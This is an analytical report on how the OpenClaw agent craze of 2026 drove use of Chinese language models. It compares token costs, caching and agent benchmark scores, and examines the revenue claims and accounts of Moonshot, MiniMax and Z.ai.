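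The timing suggests that OpenClaw may have helped start the shift to Chinese models, since its share of OpenRouter's tokens roughly doubled in the week of 9 February. But MiniMax M2.5 was also growing quickly that month, and the CNBC figures don't separate OpenClaw from other software. American companies kept moving towards Chinese models long after OpenClaw declined in April and May, which suggests that most of the later shift had other causes.

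Estimates for July are higher but inconsistent. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg for a share of roughly 60% and GuruFocus, a financial data company, for 63% in the first week of the month. Fortune (2026) gives 58% in mid-July and calls it a record, which conflicts with the earlier 63% figure. The sources may define a US company differently or average over different periods. In its 2025 study, OpenRouter assigned users to countries by billing address, so it could count an American company's foreign subsidiary as foreign and a foreign team with an American account as American.

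## Price and agent performance of the Chinese models

Price is the usual explanation for why OpenClaw's users chose Chinese models. Even if an agent finds nothing to do all day, its 48 heartbeats send about 4.8 million input tokens when each includes a full conversation history. Those tokens cost at most about $2.88 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K2.5, compared with about $30 on Claude Opus, Anthropic's most capable model line in March, with OpenClaw's default five-minute cache.

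Even a cheap model has to call the right tool, in the right format, dozens of times in a row, and each mistake leads to another full-context call. In tests inside OpenClaw, the Chinese models nearly matched the American models on short office tasks but were well behind on long, difficult ones.

### How Kimi K2.5 works

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the company made the model by further training the older, text-only Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.

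Moonshot AI's model card lists one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but only 32 billion are active for any one token. The model is a mixture of experts: many of its parameters belong to 384 small networks, called "experts", and it uses only eight of them for each token.

Kimi K2.5 is cheaper to run because it skips most of its trillion parameters for each token. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so Kimi K2.5 needs about 64 billion operations per token. Using all of its parameters would take about 2 trillion, or 31 times as many.

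The vendor still has to keep all trillion parameters in memory, which takes several expensive processors even if only one person is using the model. The saving per token therefore depends on many users sharing the machines, which suits a cloud company much better than someone with a Mac Mini. Relating each new token to a long context also takes computation, which using fewer active experts doesn't reduce.

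Kimi K2.5 can take in 262,144 tokens at once, usually written as 256K. The 30-call example fits easily, since its last call sends 78,000 tokens. If the calls kept growing at the same rate, they would reach the limit at about the 122nd call.

Moonshot also trained the model to split work among parallel agents, which it calls an agent swarm. One model, the orchestrator, divides a task and hands the parts to copies of a model that doesn't change during training. The orchestrator's reward in training has three parts:

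reward = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first term measures how well the whole task went. The second rewards starting sub-agents at all, because Moonshot found that the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. The third rewards sub-agents for finishing their work, which stops the orchestrator from starting dozens of pointless ones. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only the first term remains.

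Moonshot measures the swarm's speed in "critical steps", which count the main agent's steps and those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If the main agent takes two steps and three sub-agents working in parallel take 10, 10 and 15, the user waits for 17 steps but pays for all 37. Moonshot's claim that a swarm can finish up to 4.5 times faster therefore doesn't imply a smaller bill.

At launch, the swarm was a test feature on Moonshot's own website. OpenClaw manages sub-agents itself, so choosing Kimi K2.5 in OpenClaw didn't give users the whole system. They may still have benefited from the model's swarm training. Willison took the swarm claim to mean that the model was better at long sequences of tool calls and had practiced dividing tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, describes K2.5 as the most openly documented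 industrial case of a trained orchestrator among those it covers.

Moonshot's coding scores are a poor predictor of performance in OpenClaw because the company ran the main software-repair tests in its own harness, with a handful of tools and instructions tailored to the tasks. It recommends its own API for reproducing its results and offers a tool for checking the accuracy of other companies that host the model.

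In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is common and often legitimate. Lichtenberg (2026) described a long-running debate over where standard practice ends and fraud begins.

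### What one task costs

Moonshot AI's *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.5 Pricing* lists $0.60 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 for cached input and $3 for output. A 3 April copy of the company's price page has the same figures, so they very probably applied in March too.

The table's Claude prices are those that *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists for Opus 4.8, a later version than March's Opus 4.6. The price had probably not changed much. In early February, Tech Wire Asia put Kimi's input price at about a ninth of that of leading proprietary models and its output price at about an eighth, which implies that those models cost roughly $5 for input and $24 for output. The GPT-5 prices come from Bai and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's newest model in March, but the table includes it as an example of a cheaper American model.

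The task is the 30-call example, which uses 1.47 million input tokens and 9,000 output tokens. With caching, 78,000 of the input tokens are new and 1,392,000 come from the cache.

| | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $0.60 | $1.25 | $5.00 |
| Input written to the cache | $0.60 | $1.25 | $6.25 |
| Input read from the cache | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
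| Output | $3.00 | $10.00 | $25.00 |
| **The task without caching** | **$0.91** | **$1.93** | **$7.58** |
| **The task with caching** | **$0.21** | **$0.36** | **$1.41** |

Opus costs 8.3 times as much as Kimi without caching and 6.6 times as much with it. The gap narrows because Anthropic charges a tenth of its ordinary input price for cached text, while Moonshot charges a sixth. For agents, the cached price matters more than the advertised input price because most of the text they send is repeated.

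The price gap between Kimi and GPT-5 is much smaller, at 15 cents for a long task. Someone leaving Opus to save money would have got most of the savings by moving to GPT-5. Price therefore better explains why users left the most expensive American models than why they chose a Chinese one.

Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so other companies can sell it for less than Moonshot does. ModelCompare, a price-comparison site, lists one seller at $0.375 for input and $2 for output. But without a discount for cached text, the example would cost $0.57 from that seller, more than twice Moonshot's price with caching.

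### The claim of 1 yuan against $9

According to Caixin's digest, 53AI founder Yang Fangxian put the cost of two OpenClaw tasks at about 1 yuan (14 cents) on a Chinese model and $9 on an overseas one, or about 64 times as much. The digest doesn't name the models or the tasks.

The comparison's cost for the Chinese model is realistic. By the same method as before, a ten-call task on Kimi K2.5 with caching costs about 5.7 cents, so two such tasks would cost about 0.8 yuan. On Opus, the same two tasks would cost $0.88 with caching and $3.05 without. To reach $9, the overseas model would have to cost much more per token than Opus or use far more tokens for the same work.

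List prices alone can't produce a 64-fold gap between Kimi and Opus. Even if Kimi read all its input from the cache and Opus read none, Opus's input would cost 50 times as much, or 62.5 times if Anthropic also charged for writing every token to the cache. Output prices differ only about eightfold.

Yang may have been comparing a free or discounted Chinese model with a badly configured overseas one. A real user could have seen such a price difference, but it's a poor measure of the usual one. In Ding and colleagues' tests, two average tasks cost 22 cents on Kimi K2.5 and $2.70 on Opus 4.6, about 12 times as much.

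### PinchBench

The best-known test of models in OpenClaw is PinchBench, which the American company Kilo Code built to help people choose a model. Kilo also sells access to hundreds of models and a hosted version of OpenClaw called KiloClaw, so it has a commercial interest in people comparing models but no obvious interest in which one wins.

Kilo's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* lists the 23 tasks in the first version. In the easiest, the agent has to give a greeting. In others, it has to make a calendar file, politely decline a meeting, sort emails by urgency, write a small weather program, or remember a fact between sessions. Kilo grades some tasks with a program that checks the files and the record of the run, some by having Claude Opus judge the quality of the work, and some with both methods. Claude Opus could give higher grades to writing in Claude's style, but this can't affect the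 tasks that only a program grades.

In a March snapshot from OpenClaw Report, an anonymous website, Claude Opus 4.6 came first and Kimi K2.5 was less than a percentage point behind. Wizwand's *Real-World Agent on PinchBench* (2026), from a site that collects benchmark results, gives both average and best scores for late March:

| Model | Average (OpenClaw Report) | Average (Wizwand) | Best run (Wizwand) |
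|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 81.6% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.1% | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.7 | – | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| GLM-5 | – | 80.3% | 86.4% |

Opus 4.6 has the highest average score, while GPT-5.4 had the best single run. Each of the 23 tasks is worth 4.3 percentage points, so Kimi's 0.7-point gap behind Opus is about a sixth of one task. A gap this small is almost no evidence of which model is better, but it suggests that Kimi could handle this kind of work about as well as Opus.

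SuanNi's *PinchBench Reveals Real‑World Performance of LLMs on OpenClaw Tasks* gives a very different snapshot, with Kimi K2.5 at 93.4% and MiniMax M2.5 at only 35.5%. Kimi's figure may come from its best run. MiniMax's is suspiciously low, since the older M2.1 averages 82.7% in a later ranking.

In *PinchBench 2.0 is here*, Kilo later described several faults in the first version that could cause such results. The ranking ignored how many tasks a model had attempted, so an agent that ran one easy task and scored 100% would have ranked above one that ran all 23 and scored 94.8%. At least one task was close to impossible, and grading sometimes began before the record of the run was complete, which produced wrong scores without any warning.

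The second version has 148 tasks, including log analysis, meeting minutes and software maintenance. Kilo chose the additions after comparing the test with more than 780 examples of what people do with OpenClaw. It also began adjusting scores for the number of tasks attempted.

These changes don't seem to have fixed every ranking. Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw*, from around June, recommends Kimi K2.6 as the fastest model and the best value, with an average time of 1 minute 19 seconds and a cost of one cent per run. Most other recent models on the list took 150 to 280 minutes. Kimi's best score was exactly 100%, so at least one of its runs probably covered only a task or two. The list also seems to mix runs of the two versions, since many older models took about 20 minutes.

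Excluding the Kimi row, the best Chinese models were still close to the best American ones on this kind of work. A fast version of Claude Opus 4.8 led with an average of 93.5%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max at 92.5% and the ordinary Opus 4.8 at 90.5%. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 averaged 89.7%.

### Harder tasks

WildClawBench also runs models in OpenClaw, but its 60 tasks are much harder. In one, the agent has to clip the goals from a football match video, and in another it has to arrange a meeting over several rounds of email. Others involve finding contradictions between search results or getting undocumented software to work. According to the abstract of *WildClawBench*, a task takes about eight minutes and more than 20 tool calls on average. Programs check the files and any side effects, and a model judges whatever programs can't check.

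These are the results for models from around the time of the March story:

| Model | Score | Cost of all 60 tasks | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.6% | $81.00 | 508 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3% | $19.80 | 350 min |
| GLM-5 | 42.6% | $11.40 | 373 min |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 40.2% | $26.40 | 458 min |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.8% | $6.60 | 406 min |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 27.1% | $9.60 | 542 min |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 26.7% | $6.60 | 430 min |

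Kimi K2.5 trails Opus 4.6 by more than 20 points on this benchmark, although the two were nearly level on PinchBench. Both results are believable because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. A model can reliably make calendar files and still fail at a long task that involves video, several tools and a difficult codebase. Many of OpenClaw's new users in March probably wanted simpler work, like making calendar files.

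Kimi K2.5 and StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash were the cheapest of these models, at 11 cents per task. Step 3.5 Flash also had a free version on OpenRouter, which Ding and colleagues made the default in their test software. Z.ai's GLM-5 was the strongest Chinese model in the table and cost 19 cents per task. MiniMax M2.5 cost more than Kimi and scored lower, yet it processed more tokens on OpenRouter in February, so users evidently chose it for reasons other than price and score.

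MiMo-V2-Pro is the clearest exception to the pattern of cheap Chinese models. It cost a third more than GPT-5.4 and scored ten points lower, but it was the most-used Chinese model on OpenRouter in the last full week of March. Part of the cost came from OpenClaw. It cost 44 cents per task in OpenClaw and 15 cents in Claude Code, though its score in Claude Code was about ten points lower than in OpenClaw. GPT-5.4, by contrast, was cheapest in OpenClaw.

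Kimi K2.5 was slower than GPT-5.4 but faster than Opus 4.6. It produced text quickly, at 109.5 tokens per second according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article published around its release. But the time a task takes also depends on how many calls the model makes and how much it writes before each one. In July, *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026) reported that the newer Kimi K3 was very slow at first, although outside measurements showed a speed of about 62 tokens per second.

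### When a low price per token misleads

*The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study of 336 comparisons between models on the same task, in which the model with the lower listed price cost more about a third of the time. Repeated calls with the same question also varied substantially in cost.

One reason is hidden reasoning, text that a model produces before its answer and the user pays for but doesn't see. In *Switchcraft* (2026), OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano produced an average of 272 output tokens per question, but only 66 were visible. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and one tokenizer in the same test produced about twice as many input tokens as another.

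*OckBench* (2025) contains a more extreme case. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B used 116,200 tokens per problem and solved 21.5% of the problems, while a much larger model from the same family used 26,200 and solved 67.5%. The small model used about 14 times as many tokens per correct answer, so it would be cheaper only if its price per token were less than a fourteenth of the larger model's.

Input makes up most of an agent's bill, so reasoning matters less. In the 30-call example, ten times as much output would raise the cost on Kimi from $0.21 to $0.46, assuming the extra text didn't stay in the history. Extra calls raise the cost more because each one resends the context.

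Failures add a cost that no price list includes, the user's time. Suppose an attempt costs c in tokens, checking it takes time worth h, and it succeeds with probability p. If the user tries again until it works, the average cost of a success is

(c + h) / p

The WildClawBench scores give only a rough estimate of p, because the benchmark gives partial credit and a model that fails a task once may fail it every time. If the user's time is valued at zero, a success costs $0.36 on Kimi K2.5, $0.66 on GPT-5.4 and $2.62 on Opus 4.6.

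But Opus becomes cheaper than Kimi once checking an attempt costs more than $1.73, or about three and a half minutes at $30 an hour. GPT-5.4 becomes cheaper than Kimi above 24 cents, or less than half a minute. For hard tasks, Kimi was therefore a bargain mainly for people who didn't mind checking its work or didn't check it at all. For tasks like PinchBench's, where the success rates were almost the same, checking time would hardly change the comparison.

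### Subscriptions and coding plans

All these calculations assume that users pay by the token, but many Claude users didn't in March. People with a Pro or Max subscription could use it with OpenClaw and pay only the flat fee, as long as they stayed within the plan's usage limits.

On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscribers use their subscription limits in OpenClaw. Its email to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), applied the change to "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". Anthropic said such tools "put an outsized strain on our systems". Subscribers could still use Claude in OpenClaw if they paid separately for the extra usage. The Next Web (2026) reported that some faced costs up to 50 times as high as before, and that Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all third-party harnesses within weeks.

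Anthropic softened the change with a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance, according to the blog Virtual Uncle (2026). OpenAI's Codex subscriptions, by contrast, still worked with outside harnesses at the time, and an OpenAI employee publicly endorsed that use on the day of Anthropic's announcement.

Running ten tasks like the 30-call example every day for a month would cost about $420 on Opus and $64 on Kimi K2.5, at API prices with caching. The new rule therefore gave heavy users a strong reason to switch, but it came too late to explain the March reports. Before April, subscriptions had let OpenClaw users run Claude for less than its API prices.

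The Chinese total on OpenRouter fell by more than half in the week after 4 April, when it should have risen if many of these subscribers had moved to Chinese models there. The drop in traffic to the free Qwen models could have hidden some new users. Others may have gone to OpenAI or to a Chinese vendor's own subscription, which OpenRouter wouldn't have recorded.

The Chinese vendors' coding plans were an alternative. Virtual Uncle lists plans from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Z.ai that worked with OpenClaw. Moonshot's coding subscription, which OpenClaw had supported since the end of January, cost $15 to $200 a month when K2.5 launched. At API prices with caching, $15 would pay for about 70 of the 30-call tasks, so the cheapest plan could save money for someone who ran more than two or three a day, if its usage allowance covered them.

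Coding plans also let users pay one vendor for another company's model. ModelCompare lists Kimi K2.5 among the models in Alibaba's plan, so a user could pay Alibaba to use Kimi.

### Prices and results since March

The WildClawBench results from the summer of 2026 show how much the Chinese models have improved, and that they are no longer uniformly cheap:

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost of all 60 tasks |
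|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 67.2% | $56.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 64.7% | $95.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 58.2% | $37.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 57.5% | $28.43 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 54.5% | $40.08 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 54.2% | $17.10 |
| Hy3 | Tencent | 49.7% | $2.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 43.7% | $12.00 |

Kimi K3 scores higher than Opus 4.6 did, but running the 60 tasks on it cost six times as much as on Kimi K2.5. The American models GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 score higher than K3 and cost less. An OpenClaw user who chose Kimi for its price in March would have little reason to choose K3 on price.

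The leaderboard lists an even higher cost, $72.31, for another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7 Code. This figure is probably a mistake, because Ding and colleagues calculated it with prices of $6.50 for input and $27 for output, which would make the model more expensive than Claude Opus. If those prices are in yuan, the 60 tasks cost about $10.

Tencent's Hy3 now fits the March description of a cheap Chinese model much better than Kimi does. Hy3 scores almost the same as GPT-5.4 for about a ninth of the cost, and two average tasks on it cost 7 cents, half of what Yang quoted in March.

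## What the vendors earned

Chinese vendors' revenue from token sales rose steeply in the first half of 2026, but their profits did not. MiniMax and Z.ai, which are listed in Hong Kong and publish accounts, together lost about $670 million over that period. Moonshot AI doesn't publish accounts, and its best-known revenue claim probably concerned less than $6 million.

### The 20-day claim

Moonshot reportedly earned more in 20 days after releasing Kimi K2.5 than in all of 2025. The claim dates back to at least 23 February 2026, when GMT8 Press' *Income in the past 20 days exceeds the full year* (2026) credited it to several unnamed sources. TechNode repeated it from Tech Web the next day. Both reports attribute the growth to API use and paying users around the world, and say more revenue now comes from abroad than from China. Neither gives an amount for either period or mentions OpenClaw.

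The claim refers to revenue, but the reports don't define the term, and the unnamed source could have meant cash received, recorded revenue or an annual run rate. If a customer pays $120 for a year's subscription, the vendor receives $120 in cash at once but records only $10 of revenue in the first month. Multiplying that month's revenue by twelve gives a run rate of $120 a year.

In early March, CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, put Moonshot's current revenue at just over $100 million a year. Twenty days at that rate would bring in about $5.5 million, and the 20 days before 23 February probably brought in less, because revenue was growing. The claim can therefore be true as worded only if Moonshot earned less than about $5.5 million in all of 2025.

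Moonshot has not published its 2025 revenue. A figure that low would be surprising, but not impossible, for a company whose chatbot once had more than 20 million monthly users. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek earned about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That puts DeepSeek's 2025 revenue at only about $7 million, in a year when it was far better known than Moonshot. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* reports that Moonshot began charging for Kimi K2 only in October 2025, so a comparison limited to that model would start from a very small base.

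The claim would be more plausible if the sources were counting cash received. Jiemian reported that some business customers had made spending commitments and prepayments in the tens of millions of dollars to secure computing capacity. One such prepayment would exceed the 20 days' revenue, although the customer might not use the tokens for months.

OpenClaw's traffic on OpenRouter can't account for much of the money. The agent averaged about 270 billion tokens a day there in February, or 5.4 trillion in 20 days. If all those tokens had gone to Kimi K2.5 on Moonshot's own servers, in the same proportions as in the 30-call example, Moonshot would have received about $780,000 with caching and $3.3 million without, but much of the traffic went to other models. OpenClaw users who bought a Kimi subscription or an API key directly from Moonshot could have added more, but their number isn't public.

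The claim changed again as investors retold it. Barrier and Nie (2026) wrote in *Behind the Term Sheet*, an article from the investment firm Cathay Innovation, that K2.5's "monthly revenue" had passed the 2025 total within 20 days and that revenue then doubled every month. Three doublings from early March would have brought the annual rate to $800 million by early June, but the reported rate in mid-June was $300 million.

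### Moonshot's growth after March

Most of Moonshot's later figures are for "ARR", which can mean annual recurring revenue or annual run rate. According to LatePost, the first traditionally counts stable subscriptions, while the second scales up all recent revenue, including API calls and one-off projects. API revenue can fall sharply if users switch models, so a run rate based on a good month is a weak forecast.

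*China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) gives the April and June figures. *Moonshot AI*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, covers the funding rounds and the summer. The August figure is partly an estimate, based on Sacra's comparison of revenue with valuation.

| | Annualized revenue | Valuation at funding |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | – | $4.3 billion |
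| Early March 2026 | over $100 million | – |
| April | $200 million | – |
| May | – | $20 billion |
| June | $300 million | – |
| July | – | $35 billion |
| August | about $1 billion | – |
| October | – | about $50 billion |

The sharpest rise in revenue came after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, when the OpenClaw craze in China was already fading. Sacra lists K3's prices as $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. At those prices, the 30-call task costs 79 cents with caching, up from 21 cents on K2.5, so Moonshot can earn nearly four times as much from the same number of tokens. In September, Post Today's *จีนผงาด! Moonshot AI ตั้งเป้าโกยรายได้ 2 พันล้านเหรียญภายในสิ้นปี* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion in annual revenue by the end of the year, mainly because of K3.

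Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay. TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* ("Kimi has an ARR of $300 million, so why is it still chasing investors for money?") reports that Moonshot stopped taking new users on 19 July, two days after K3's release, and reserved its computing capacity for existing subscribers. In November, TMTPost's *Kimi 半年三次道歉* ("Kimi apologises three times in half a year") described the third apology, which was over how quickly users' allowances ran out.

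Investors have supplied much more money than customers have. The July round alone brought in $3.5 billion, nearly twelve times June's annualized revenue. According to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), Moonshot has also filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A public prospectus would normally include the 2025 accounts, which would show how large the base of the 20-day claim was.

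### The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax's revenue for 2025 was $79.0 million, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). Its net loss was $1.87 billion, most of it from changes in the value of financial instruments, KELO reported. Before MiniMax's listing in January 2026, investors held preferred shares that counted as a debt in its accounts. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares, and MiniMax recorded the increase as a loss, although it paid no cash. At the listing, the preferred shares became ordinary shares and no longer counted as a debt.

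The accounts for the first half of 2026 show the business more clearly because this item had shrunk to $31.0 million. The table's unaudited figures come from MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), with yuan converted at the rate Z.ai used. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, mainly computing. "Adjusted" losses exclude share-based pay and changes in the value of financial instruments.

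| January–June 2026 | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $116.6 million | $142 million |
| API and platform revenue | $73.9 million | $123 million |
| The same, compared with a year earlier | 8 times | 28 times |
| Gross margin, whole company | 17.9% | 26.4% |
| Research and development | $296.9 million | $317 million |
| Loss | $358.0 million | $308 million |
| Adjusted loss | $293.0 million | $292 million |

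Even without the accounting items, MiniMax had an operating loss of about $333 million after subtracting selling, administrative and research costs from gross profit. Most of that loss came from the cost of developing models, which doesn't depend on how many tokens customers use.

MiniMax's gross margin fell in the first half of 2026, although the company presents it as an improvement on the 12.1% of a year earlier. The margin for all of 2025 was 25.4%. Subtracting the first half of that year leaves second-half revenue of $48.6 million and gross profit of $16.4 million, a margin of about 34%. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose by $68 million from the previous six months, but gross profit rose by only $4.4 million.

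Its platform revenue covers API calls, business services and a subscription called Token Plan, with no separate figure for agents. Revenue from mainland China grew more than fivefold, compared with about threefold elsewhere. That fits a Chinese agent craze, although 61% of the total came from outside the mainland.

Z.ai has linked its business to OpenClaw much more directly. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its former English name, Knowledge Atlas, said that OpenClaw had "prematurely ignited a token consumption frenzy" and that demand for computing had exceeded supply since February. In March the company launched Claw Plan, a subscription for OpenClaw users, which had 100,000 subscribers after two days and 400,000 after 20 days.

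The 400,000 subscribers are the best evidence that the craze brought a vendor paying customers, though the revenue may have been modest. If each paid 40 yuan a month, the total would be 16 million yuan a month, about 12% of Z.ai's average monthly API revenue in the first half of the year. The wave of uninstalling in March suggests that some subscribers may also have cancelled after the first month.

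Z.ai's API revenue rose from 190.4 million yuan in all of 2025 to 825.2 million yuan in the first half of 2026. In August, the company attributed the growth in its API business mainly to better models, longer tasks and more users. The business's gross margin rose from 18.9% to 24.6%, which the company attributed partly to higher prices.

The latest run rates are far higher than the half-year accounts suggest. LatePost reports $1.6 billion for Z.ai in August and more than $800 million for MiniMax. Z.ai's figure works out to $133 million a month, nearly as much as it earned in the first half of the year. Business may have grown that fast, but neither company has explained which kind of ARR it means, and a run rate based on a few exceptional days would produce a similar jump.

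### How tokens can bring in little money

Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash in August, Z.ai tested it anonymously on OpenRouter and the coding platform OpenCode, where it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Anonymous test models are usually free, so Z.ai probably earned nothing from those tokens, though it got publicity and a chance to test the model under heavy load.

Caching reduces vendors' income from paid tokens. In the 30-call example, Moonshot receives an average of 14 cents per million tokens, although its list price for new input to K2.5 was 60 cents. On a flat-fee plan, additional tokens usually raise the vendor's costs without raising its income.

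Users of an open-weight model may also pay a company other than its developer. The American companies Fireworks AI and Together AI, for example, host Moonshot's Kimi models and sell access to them. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives some of its simpler work to Kimi K2.6, and that the AI company Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. Whether Moonshot earned anything from these uses depends on where the models were running.

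Moonshot changed its terms with K3, and companies that sell access to models must now sign a separate agreement before using it commercially if that business brings in more than $20 million in any 12 months. According to Sacra, Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing agreements with smaller platforms and was seeking up to 30% of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A 30% share could be worth more to Moonshot than hosting K3 itself, because licensing requires almost no computing. By comparison, Z.ai keeps less than 25% of its API revenue after direct costs.

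Suppose a vendor sells one trillion tokens a month at an average of 50 cents per million, and its computing costs are 35 cents per million. It then adds a small model at a tenth of the price, roughly the gap between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash. The small model costs 4 cents per million tokens to run and attracts another four trillion tokens.

| | Large model only | Small model at a tenth of the price | Small model free |
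|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 5 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Revenue | $500,000 | $700,000 | $500,000 |
| Revenue per million tokens | $0.50 | $0.14 | $0.10 |
| Computing cost | $350,000 | $510,000 | $510,000 |
| Gross profit | $150,000 | $190,000 | −$10,000 |

The vendor's volume grows fivefold, which would look impressive on OpenRouter, but its gross profit rises by only 27%. If the vendor gives the small model away, it loses money at the same volume. The costs in this example are invented. A free model can still pay off later if its users move to a paid one.

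Something similar may have happened at Z.ai, despite its slogan of rising volume and rising prices. In August the company reported that its platform's token volume had grown more than 40-fold since the start of the year and its average API selling price had risen by about 101%. Together, those increases would have multiplied revenue more than 80 times. But a run rate of $1.6 billion implies monthly revenue only about 33 times Z.ai's monthly API average in the second half of 2025. On these numbers, revenue per token fell by at least a sixth.

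Z.ai's margin also suggests that its revenue per token did not double. The company reported that its computing cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year. If the price had also doubled, direct costs would have dropped from 81% of API revenue to about 8%, but they were 75% in the first half of the year. Part of the improvement may have come after June. Z.ai may also have calculated the average price from paid API calls alone while including free and subscription tokens in the volume. In that case, its price and volume claims could both be correct, and the average token would still bring in less revenue than before.

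### Who raised prices

The shortage of computing capacity allowed some vendors to charge more, even though the attraction of Chinese models in March had been their cheap tokens.

| 2026 | Vendor | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February | Z.ai | Coding plan up 30%; no more discount on a first purchase |
| By March | Z.ai | API prices 83% above the end of 2025 |
| July | Moonshot | Kimi K3 launches at five times K2.5's prices for new input and output |
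| By late August | Z.ai | Average API price about 101% above the start of the year; coding plans also dearer |

Z.ai's February price increase came before the queue in Shenzhen, and management attributed it to the company's technological lead. Demand still exceeded what Z.ai could serve after the API price increase, which suggests that many customers had reasons besides low prices for choosing its models. Moonshot's price rise is different because it came with K3, a new and much larger model. Fortune called K3 expensive by Chinese standards, at $15 per million output tokens compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4.

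### Cloud companies and subsidies

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance could sell OpenClaw's users both servers and model access. A seller collects server rent whether or not the agent does anything useful, even from owners who lose interest but forget to cancel.

The cloud companies also gain when model developers spend more. Z.ai's direct costs rose more than sevenfold in the first half of 2026, to 702 million yuan, mainly because of fees for computing services. MiniMax said its research costs grew mainly because of cloud services for training. Some of these payments may have gone to the same companies that promoted OpenClaw. Alibaba and Tencent also own shares in Moonshot, so they benefit from its higher valuation even if its token sales make no profit.

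The cloud companies' earnings from OpenClaw itself are unknown. A basic server for one agent is a tiny sale for Tencent, and the free installations in Shenzhen took up staff time. The craze may have been worth more to Tencent as a way to find new cloud customers.

Local subsidies could also become vendor income, because when a grant covers a start-up's model bill, the money goes to the company selling the tokens. The Shenzhen district proposed up to 10 million yuan per project, while Z.ai's API business took in an average of nearly 14 times that amount every month in the first half of the year. The proposed limit also covered more than tokens, and it doesn't show how much the district paid out.

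### Windfall or weak monetisation?

*China's OpenClaw Boom Is a Gold Rush for AI Companies*, a March 2026 article credited to WIRED, argued that technology companies gained the most from the craze. Ordinary users had started paying for servers and tokens before discovering they couldn't make the agent work. The article described every new user as paying for API calls around the clock.

That description doesn't fit the article's main example. George Zhang, who works in online retail in Xiamen, rented a server from Tencent and bought a Kimi subscription. He hoped the agent would trade stocks for him, but after a few days it stopped producing proper reports, and he ended up using it to collect AI news. With a flat-fee subscription, his agent's round-the-clock calls would have added to Moonshot's costs but not to his bill. Even a user who paid by the token would have spent only about 50 cents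 a day on an idle K2.5 agent with a short history, before any caching discount. The article is good evidence of why people paid, but it is based on half a dozen users and includes no vendor revenue figures.

Yicai Global took the opposite view in November. It argued that Chinese models had become part of users' workflows, but that Chinese vendors had trouble making money from their lead in traffic because foreign models remained highly competitive for high-value paid work. It gave no revenue figures either.

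Revenue at Z.ai and MiniMax grew too fast to be called weak, but "windfall" is misleading because neither company made a profit. Chinese vendors' revenue also looks small compared with their traffic. The August revenue run rates of Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot totaled about $3.4 billion, while KELO put OpenAI's at more than $20 billion already in 2025. DeepSeek, which dominated OpenRouter by the autumn, had revenue of only about $70 million in the first seven months of the year, half of what Z.ai brought in over six months.

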